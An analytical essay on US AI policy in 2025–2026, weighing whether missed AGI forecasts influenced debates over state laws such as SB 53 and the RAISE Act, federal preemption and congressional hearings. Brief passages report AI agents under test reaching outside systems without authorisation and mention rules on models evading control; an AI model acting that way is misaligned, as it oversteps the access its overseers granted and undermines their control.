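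Both sides were well funded. Leading the Future had more than $100 million for the midterm elections, from backers that included a16z, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. According to Platformer, Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 and had set up four committees to fight state regulation. Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, pledged $50 million. Bores lost his race, although supporters of regulation spent more on it than opponents did. According to Fortune (2026), pro-safety committees, including one that Anthropic backed, spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

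Each camp used the other's financial interests as an argument against it. Bores told NOTUS that his opponents were making a venture capital investment whose returns "could be trillions". His opponents stand to gain from lighter rules, just as Anthropic may gain from a reputation for safety. Those interests are a good reason to check each side's figures, but they don't show whether a reporting duty is worth its cost.

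### Free-market and technology-optimist writers

Free-market think tanks gave much the same reasons as the investors. In September 2025, Lyons argued in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, that general legal principles already cover harm done with AI, and that special liability rules would favour rich organisations over start-ups and charities. R Street argued that the growing number of state proposals made a federal framework urgent. Neither argument depends on when AGI will arrive.

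Dean Ball is the clearest example. He proposed a federal law to preempt state AI rules in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, and described state overregulation as one of the newsletter's oldest subjects. But his reaction to GPT-5 showed that he also thought AI was advancing quickly.

Some technology optimists objected that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong. In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They complained that the safety movement has no standard argument or single text for them to answer. A critic cannot call a prediction unfalsifiable and also say that events have disproved it, so the two complaints can both be right only if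 they concern different claims. A missed date can disprove "AGI will arrive by 2027", but "AGI will be dangerous when it comes" cannot be disproved until AGI exists.

The most ambitious use of failed predictions is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He places the fear of AI at the end of a century of similar fears. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. After 1945 people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1980s they feared that soot from burning cities would block the sun. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of materials and be overwhelmed by its own waste.

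Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in the same way. Thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then offer a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two, based on weaker assumptions that they state carefully. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. When nothing has happened after twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

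He applies this to *AI 2027* more accurately than several newspapers had in January, and quotes the team's note on its most likely year and its medians. He complains that forecasters who speak only of possible scenarios "are never publicly proven wrong". That is too strong for this team, because the latest of those medians was 2032, and readers can count it against the team if that year ends without AGI. The complaint is fairer for a scenario given without probabilities.

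The list of failed apocalypses is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of total destruction had come true, nobody would be left to compile the list. Predictions of lesser disasters have a more mixed record. Landau-Taylor credits some interwar writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though he says they greatly overestimated its strategic effects.

Pollution is an awkward example for anyone who argues that failed predictions show rules are needless. Landau-Taylor writes that industry was well able to solve the problem, but adds that most wealthy countries mandated the solutions during the 1970s. Regulation was part of the reason the predicted wasteland did not appear.

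He also dismisses surveys of when AGI will arrive, citing Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who argue that forecasts of such events are not informative. If they are right, both sides would lose a favourite piece of evidence, and critics could not cite a forecast's revision from 2028 to 2030 as a sign that AGI is far off.

Landau-Taylor does not propose any AI policy. He concedes that the failure of the vivid scenarios may have little logical bearing on the more careful case for danger, and he wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. Anyone using his essay against SB 53 would have to add their own argument about the law.

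### Sceptics who want regulation

Mock made the most sweeping claim of failure. In an essay of 2 March 2026, he wrote that the predictions of the "doomer community" had been, "nearly without exception, wrong", because "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize". New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reprints much of the essay. Mock was responding to an attempt by Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its AI. He compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched endless McDonald's advertisements and then passes a restaurant. He argued that the safety movement had spent years saying that whoever controls AI controls the future, so it should not have been surprised when a government tried to take control.

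The passages in New Savanna do not name any failed forecast, so "nearly without exception" is an unsupported assertion. Mock's point about Hegseth does not depend on that assertion, because a warning can tempt the wrong people whether or not it is accurate, and an accurate one might tempt them more.

Mock wanted nearly the opposite of the administration's policy. In November 2025 he had urged states to pass "meaningful guardrails", enforce transparency requirements and reject federal preemption. He was most concerned about children and about families who say that chatbots encouraged a relative's suicide. He disclosed that he had once lobbied for Amazon, where his surest way to stop a bill was to slow the legislature down until it ran out of time. He thought the AI industry was now doing the same to the states.

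Marcus took up Mock's essay the same day. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up. By insisting that AGI was near, he wrote, they had given AI companies free publicity, made investors and officials think that language models were vital to the nation, and drawn attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. He feared that people would ignore the warning when AGI did come.

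It is hard to tell how much of the boom this explains. Marcus wrote only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth had been so aggressive, and the companies' leaders were promising AGI too. But Landau-Taylor, who has different aims, agrees about how it began, writing that Eliezer Yudkowsky's early predictions of superintelligence helped inspire Altman, Musk and Amodei to create their AI laboratories. If he is right, the warnings played some part in starting the race, whatever effect they had on it later.

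Marcus also quoted his own mid-2025 forecast. In it, he listed weaknesses of language models, such as breaking the rules of chess and inventing facts, and wrote that expecting solutions to all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". The shorter of those periods ends in mid-2027. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and he wrote that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

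The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had made a similar case before GPT-5 came out. In a 2025 report, it argued that talk of imminent AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives, and that warnings of human extinction make flawed products look all-powerful. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It was less careful with the companies' own forecasts, writing that AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away" and citing Altman's *Reflections*, which gives no date for AGI.

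The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* opposes weak national rules that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and its *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* asks legislators to keep speaking out against preemption.

The institute's report also cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who deny that AGI is a milestone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted parties, which pleases accelerationists. But Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to gather evidence about AI's risks and make society more resilient to them, and a law requiring companies to report incidents fits those aims well.

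These critics and the White House start from a similar premise, that AGI is not about to arrive. They reach opposite conclusions about state regulation because of their other premises, not because of the missed or revised date. Mock and the AI Now Institute argue that existing AI already does serious harm, so states should be free to regulate it. The White House argues that state laws cost too much and help China, so Congress should override them.

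Krishnan is the clearest case of an official who shared the sceptics' complaint but did not adopt their remedy. According to Marcus, he was angry about the revised *AI 2027* dates, and he worked for an administration that wanted to preempt the state laws Mock was defending. An opponent of SB 1047 can fairly quote Mock, who thought the bill put theoretical dangers ahead of present ones. An advocate of federal preemption who quotes Mock on failed forecasts should add that he wanted the states to keep their power to regulate AI.

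## How the argument changed in 2026

In August 2025 Sacks and Krishnan could point to GPT-5, a new model that had disappointed many of its users. By spring 2026 this evidence no longer held, because the newest models were clearly much better than GPT-5. Most opponents of frontier AI rules still opposed them but gave different reasons, hardly any of which depended on a missed AGI date.

### Why "progress has stalled" became hard to say

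In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's January table listed GPT-5 at 214 minutes, so the horizon had more than quadrupled in seven or eight months. At the seven-month doubling time METR published in 2025, it would have only about doubled. METR also warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The figure is therefore good evidence that progress has not stalled, though it is poor evidence of how fast the horizon is growing.

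Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the pace Epoch had measured since 2024, so on this measure AI progress neither stalled nor accelerated sharply.

Some policy organisations adjusted, including the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" on 2 November. Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic when the programme began in 2023, and that the technology was advancing "with no signs of slowing".

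Releases could still disappoint. In late October the podcaster Liron Shapira discussed falling technology shares and the missing productivity boost with the author Robert Wright in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, and his notes to the episode call the release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon "lukewarm". The release could easily have become another GPT-5 episode, but Google announced a successor two weeks later. By 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had rolled out four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Google claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. If anyone had declared a plateau because of Argon, the next models would have made the claim look doubtful within about a month.

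The events of summer 2026 changed the debate more than any benchmark did. AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation, and companies paused some of their training. SB 53's rules on models that evade control had rested mostly on expectations in 2025, but their supporters could now cite actual incidents. These incidents do not show that an AI had lasting goals of its own or could have escaped permanently, but a duty to report incidents does not depend on either being true.

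### What opponents said instead

The argument intensified in September. On the 8th, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the improvement of the most capable models, and Altman agreed.

Marc Hyden came closest to the old argument in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an opinion piece of 21 September. He began with two examples unrelated to AI, the apocalypse that the Mayan calendar supposedly set for December 2012 and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". The deadlines for the two AI forecasts he quotes have not yet passed. Coxon thought things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and a colleague put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade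 above 10%.

So Hyden's argument depends on AI warnings belonging in the same class as the Mayan calendar, not on a missed AGI date. This is hard to defend when the people giving the warnings work on the systems in question and can cite test results. The colleague's forecast will not be easy to refute either. If we trusted the colleague as much as someone who saw no danger, a safe decade would lower our trust in the colleague only from 50% to 47%.

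Hyden wanted companies to regulate themselves, and he cited Anthropic's discovery that foreign adversaries had tried to use its AI to build weapons. That is a fair example of a company catching misuse, but also evidence that the misuse is real.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in UnHerd three days later, Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. In his view, both comprehensive regulation and self-regulation mistakenly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security. He added that self-regulation has mostly succeeded in industries that could do the public little harm. Hyden and Lind therefore disagreed about the main alternative to new laws. Lind's argument does not depend on a missed AGI date either.

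Lind claims Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as an ally. But the post he quotes does not oppose new laws. In it, she wants to pursue "any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". His proposal also leaves a gap, because ordinary criminal and liability law lets a prosecutor charge a company after its model has helped someone attack a power grid, but does not require the company to publish its safety plans beforehand.

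The commentator Prakash Narayanan abandoned the premise of slow progress altogether. In a debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he said he expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, within a year. He thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take control of the future, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Sacks made the same argument about close competition in 2025, but he also claimed that AGI was overhyped.

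Competition may well lower the risk, but it cannot lower it to zero. Someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero can never change their mind, because no evidence can raise it. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have exchanged every human body for silicon, which he evidently does not count as doom, though many people would. He has also predicted that AI will be improving itself by late 2027, and if it is not, safety advocates will be able to cite his missed date against him.

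Other critics said that fear of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already doing. An essay in Prospect lists theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warned against building regulations "around a future fantasy". The essay mentions in an aside that some researchers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, and that a purpose-built computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. Its case about present harms does not depend on that missed date.

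Bode (2026) was much ruder in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, describing the alarmed researchers as overpaid young men from IT who were frightened when their company's "automatic hacking software" did what it was programmed to do. He is partly right, because an agent is doing its job when it finds security flaws during a hacking test, but not when it goes on to enter systems outside the test. Bode also insisted that software is not about to gain human-level awareness, but Coxon's warning was about self-improving superintelligence, which might be dangerous whether or not it is aware.

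Bode's underlying complaint was that America's public-interest regulators no longer work. He accepted that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or dismantle an energy grid, and that automated hacking had reached a "frightening new corner". SB 53 and the RAISE Act address these dangers, among others.

### The economic case for doubt

The writer Richard Hanania raised a better objection than these. He thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct, but he questions the separate prediction that it would transform the world. He asked, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" and how much longer people would have to wait. This resembles the argument from a missed date, since he holds forecasters to an expectation that has not come true. His objection would be stronger if he tied it to a named person who had promised a specific amount of growth by a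 specific year.

There is good evidence behind the question. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

This counts against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment and supports Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly. It is less relevant to frontier AI rules. A bank may need years to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers before an AI system saves it any money. A criminal who wants to break into that bank doesn't face these delays, so the danger from hacking can grow well before productivity figures rise.

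It is also still reasonable to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which used a demanding definition of AGI, the median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute thought experts were underestimating recent progress. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, a median 24 years away means only a 13% chance within five years.

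Even those most worried about self-improving AI say it has not fully arrived. In November Amodei wrote that today's AI cannot build its successor without human involvement, though it might be able to soon. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development or add to the danger. They therefore looked for policies that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely, so a missed AGI date would do little to weaken the case for them.

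### The White House, from Mythos to the accord

A product prompted the administration's policy change in 2026, and the change did not depend on anyone's forecast coming true. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, writes that the approach Sacks had helped build was to move fast, remove regulatory barriers and treat China as the overriding threat. According to Basu, Anthropic's Mythos posed the first serious challenge to that approach in May. Mythos and other new models were good at finding security flaws in software, and the White House began to consider government oversight of models before release.

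According to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were among those who had come to fear that adversaries would use such models against government agencies, banks and critical infrastructure. The draft order would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. Sacks persuaded Trump to delay signing it, arguing that a voluntary system could turn into one in which companies needed official permission. The order Trump signed on 2 June was still voluntary and cut the period to at most 30 days.

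Sacks won much of what he wanted, but the order was still far from his August 2025 position. The administration had treated worries about frontier models as a "Doomer" story, but now it wanted to see those models before their public release. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July that even the most deregulatory governments "suddenly change their tune" once capabilities threaten national security.

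By the time of the order, Sacks no longer held his White House post. He said on 26 March that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar and would co-chair the president's council of science advisers, as The Straits Times reported that week in *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. CBS News later dated his departure to May, but his own announcement establishes the March date. Basu still describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump.

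Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month, and he too was to continue as an outside adviser. In May he had helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree to give the government early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. He did not have to change his mind about AGI to do this, because a model can find a security flaw in a bank's software without being AGI. But the agreements show that his claim that imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" settled little about which precautions the government should take.

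Neither man is known to have withdrawn his 2025 claim. Krishnan did not mention AGI in the parts of his farewell post that appear in Financial Express' *Trump’s Indian-origin AI advisor steps down*. He listed his achievements, including the administration's AI Action Plan, and wrote of "many tough issues" ahead, such as energy and data centres.

Sacks often spoke about the danger, and his argument changed. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, reports that in May 2025, before GPT-5, he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. In September 2026 he told CBS that the fear was "becoming a panic", which politicians had an incentive to amplify before an election. He also said, "I think these risks can be managed", according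 to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Saying that the risks can be managed accepts that they are real, so the dispute becomes one over who should manage them.

In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies were setting the pace. He wrote that the companies would face enormous liability if a product enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that after the summer's incidents it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. If they refused to slow down without new regulation, he argued, people would know that they were trying to use regulation to protect their own position.

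This is a serious argument, and it works best for ordinary failures. Customers avoid unreliable software, and the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful. Liability is a weaker restraint on a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt company can pay only what it has. A company that slows down alone also lets its rivals catch up. Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, but Google's releases that autumn suggest that it was at the frontier too.

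Trump went further than Sacks. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 14 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, interrupted an on-stage interview to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax" but added that "we have to be a little careful". On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" and a new AI czar, who would be "looking for BAD" with the help of the existing courts. He did not cite a failed forecast in any of these remarks.

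Ten days later he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It gives the companies much of the freedom that Hyden and Sacks had asked for, but an external audit would have little purpose if the whole danger were a hoax.

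### From dates to motives

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily was soon partly tested. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise is consistent with Sacks's view that caution can be good business, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

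Amodei asked for laws as well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the companies, independent testing, and government power to block unsafe models. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would begin with a new model, so it would not depend on a predicted year. Anthropic now observes a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

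These proposals go far beyond the transparency laws of California and New York, and they deserve stronger objections. Sacks had made one in August, when Amodei and others were promoting a federal body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China raced ahead. Amodei's own estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones gives this objection some support. A 90-day wait for each new model could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, although the actual loss should be smaller because research could continue during the wait.

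Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. That is a good question to raise about any agency that can block a product. Amodei would require such decisions to follow a defined administrative process, but how well that safeguard would work depends on details he has yet to supply.

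Most of the other objections were about his motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the auditors would come from a movement that Anthropic's founders and funders control. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry had already called the idea of a slowdown self-serving in September and doubted that the technology counted as AGI. A conflict of interest would be a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic choose the auditors, but it would not help legislators decide whether the models need auditing.

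Sacks's reply was more specific, and legislators can check it. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. He said a start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size would "presumably" take on the full burden. The EU also uses the 10²⁵ figure. If Sacks has described the lobbying correctly, the threshold would cover many models that are far from the frontier. Congress could fix that by raising the number or by using a revenue threshold like those in California and New York.

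## How far the argument reached legislators

The best evidence that the claim that AGI forecasts have failed reached legislators would be a vote, or a change to a bill's text, that somebody could trace to it. A legislator citing a missed date in a debate would also be good evidence, and a witness or lobbyist citing one to legislators would be somewhat weaker evidence. Reports that people in the capital were talking about failed forecasts are weaker still, because such talk often has no effect.

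Only such reports have turned up in the United States. A general web search found no legislator who had cited a missed AGI date. On 18 September 2025, six weeks after GPT-5's release, a House subcommittee debated whether to override state AI laws, and nobody cited a missed date, at least up to the chairman's closing questions. These findings do not cover the legislatures of California and New York, which is a large gap. Opponents of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may have used the argument in floor debates or in letters to the governors.

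### Congress before GPT-5

In a written statement for a hearing in September 2023, almost two years before GPT-5 came out, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI that builds a weapon of mass destruction or becomes sentient and destroys humanity. Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the committee published his statement in a press release, *Sen. Cruz*. He accused the Biden administration and some of his colleagues of using doomsday scenarios to justify licences, a new regulatory agency and compulsory impact assessments.

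Part of Cruz's statement resembles the argument from a missed date. He wrote that past panics about new technology had "generally not borne out", and gave cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines as examples. This is also an argument from a track record, but the record is that of people who feared earlier technologies, not of people who made forecasts about AI. Cars are also an awkward example for an opponent of regulation, because people adapted to them partly through driving licences, speed limits and safety standards.

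The same press release quotes the R Street Institute, which opposed new rules for nearly the opposite reason. Its argument depends on AI moving fast. It said that developers update some AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before regulators finished it.

By May 2025 the leading companies had moved closer to Cruz. At a Senate hearing, Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave asked for a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Two years earlier, Altman had urged senators to regulate AI. Now he said that requiring companies to get approval before releasing new AI would be "disastrous", according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which attributes part of the shift to the new White House. Cruz was planning a law modelled on the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s. He promised it would "prevent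 needless state over-regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

Four months before the hearing, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. So the industry's turn against regulation began while its best-known executive was still predicting AGI within a few years, and three months before GPT-5 gave people reason to doubt him.

Some members of Congress were becoming more worried at the same time. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 that the leading companies were working to build AGI (CSET, *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*). On 25 June, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and defined AGI as AI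 that matches or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention (U.S. Congress, official transcript, 2025).

Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Unlike SB 53, the act would have no effect until AGI existed, and it would need a legal definition of AGI. A later AGI date would therefore be a good reason for Congress to take its time on the bill, although passing it early would cost companies little.

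Republicans at the hearing were worried too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about the risks of automating AI research, which starts the rapid take-off in *AI 2027*. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi called some of the questions excellent but thought that most of the talk assumed that beating China was what mattered. At least a few members of both parties were thus taking AGI seriously six weeks before GPT-5 was released.

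### The 99–1 vote on the moratorium

On 1 July 2025, six days after that hearing, the Senate voted on a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House had already passed a version as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Supporters chose this bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters, so under the Senate version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose federal broadband funds.

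The amount of funding that states would risk by regulating AI was in dispute until the last week. Transformer reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision fits the budget rules, first accepted the moratorium and then reopened the discussion. She seemed to want the text to make clear that states were risking a share of a new $500 million, not of the programme's whole $42.5 billion. Transformer suggested that California and New York might have kept regulating AI if only the smaller sum was at risk.

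Many Republicans opposed the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote against it in the Washington Post, and Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked their leader to remove it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later counted 17 Republican governors, 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state lawmakers who had opposed it. Transformer reported that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements supporting the moratorium.

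The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but the vote was a weaker endorsement of state regulation than the margin suggests. Even Cruz, who had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it, just after a compromise between him and Blackburn had collapsed. Once the provision was certain to fail, a senator who wanted preemption had little reason to keep defending it in a bill the party needed to pass. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had long argued for a moratorium, published an article welcoming the compromise on 30 June and another on its failure the next day, both of which Thierer (2025) cites.

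Most of the recorded objections were about states' powers and consumer protection. The Republican governors praised the rest of the bill but called this provision "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned", because it would strip states of their power to regulate AI without a proper public debate. GPT-5 cannot have affected the vote, since it came out five weeks later.

A later AGI date would have been unusually useful to supporters of this moratorium, because ten years is a long time to stop states from acting. Suppose again that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes. If the median arrival date is five years away, AGI has a 75% chance of arriving before a ten-year moratorium ends. If the median is 24 years away, as it was for the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the chance is 25%. Congress could still have passed a federal law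 during those years, but anyone who expected AGI by 2030 would have had to trust Congress to act quickly.

### The talk in Washington after GPT-5

The best evidence that the argument spread comes from Dave Kasten, who described himself in August 2025 as the "AI policy friend" of many people in Washington. In a post that Zvi quotes, Kasten was struck by how widely people in the capital were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure." Within a week, "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him about it. Kasten did not think GPT-5 was a failure.

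He was reporting what people had said to him, and he disagreed with it, so he is a fairly credible witness. But he did not say who had asked. In Washington, they could have been lobbyists, journalists, contractors or think-tank staff as well as people who draft bills. They were also asking him what would happen next, which someone can do without having decided to oppose a law.

Zvi also quotes a stronger claim from the Financial Times, which cited unnamed analysts who said that AGI was "no longer considered a risk" and that Washington had switched its attention to making American chips and models dominant around the world. He objects that this policy was older than GPT-5, since the administration had already agreed to a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates.

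A week after the launch, Transformer predicted that policymakers would "no doubt" pick up the story of a slowdown and that preparing for very powerful AI would seem less urgent to them. The prediction was sensible, but it doesn't show that this happened. Transformer also recalled that Altman had defended GPT-4's release before Congress in 2023, arguing that gradual releases give institutions time to adjust. A legislator who judges progress by the latest product can also draw the wrong conclusion from a badly managed launch.

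Disappointment with GPT-5 could just as easily lead a legislator to support more oversight. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* described a technical plateau and "a deep governance problem" at OpenAI, and cited the company's reversal over its older models. The columnist expected legal and regulatory consequences for the whole industry.

### What Congress heard that September

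On 17 September 2025 a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), chairwoman Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened by saying that some experts expect AGI in a few years and others think it is decades away, if it is possible at all. She concluded that the future of AI was "too important to leave up to chance". She had clearly heard the sceptics' view, but she treated the uncertainty as a reason to prepare.

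Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation cited GPT-5 in his opening statement as evidence of rapid progress. Two doublings of its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would take AI past an eight-hour working day. Hammond expected this in 8 to 14 months if the trend continued. METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview showed the following May that he was right.

He was less successful with another forecast. He told the subcommittee it was "now plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would exist by the end of the year, and none did. Calling something plausible is a very weak claim, but he made it under oath while urging the government to monitor frontier AI, and the date has passed, so critics could fairly hold it against him.

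Kinsey Fabrizio, the president of the Consumer Technology Association, wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. She said much of the public debate was about how AI might develop, whereas "AI is here now" and already useful. She shifted attention away from future dangers but did not claim that anyone had predicted them wrongly. She defended the pause with the usual argument that a small business could not cope with so many conflicting state bills.

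The next day, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on preemption itself. Its title presented a choice between a national strategy and "Californication". The table lists some of the views in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

| Speaker | View on state AI laws | View of AI's pace or dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | Congress should preempt state rules on frontier models | Gave no forecast |
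| Kevin Frazier, University of Texas | States should regulate the use of AI but not its development | AI has already made it easier to create biological weapons |
| Kevin Kiley, California Republican | A national framework should stop California from setting policy for everyone | Progress is exponential |
| Ted Lieu, California Democrat | Congress should regulate so that 17 states do not each do it | As a student, he thought neural networks would never work |
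| Neil Richards, Washington University | Congress should not broadly preempt state laws | Harm is certain, but nobody can predict its form |

Kiley, an opponent of California's approach, cited a failed forecast, but one that had underestimated AI and so made the technology seem more urgent. AI had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said most experts had thought was still years away. He argued that people would have only one chance to get the most powerful systems right, and that a legislature that struggled to build roads and manage forests should not be in charge of them. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, also said that AI was moving faster than people had expected even a year earlier. Neither man seems to have concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled.

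Part of Frazier's case for federal control also relied on the danger being real. He argued that AI threatens national security and economic stability, and that the Constitution gives such national matters to the federal government.

Thierer's written testimony comes closest to the industry arguments of that summer. Its first two-thirds cover compliance costs, competition with China and conflicting state laws, with nearly 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York. He complained that European regulators treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of a "theoretical future crime". He was objecting to precaution in general and named no forecaster whose prediction had failed.

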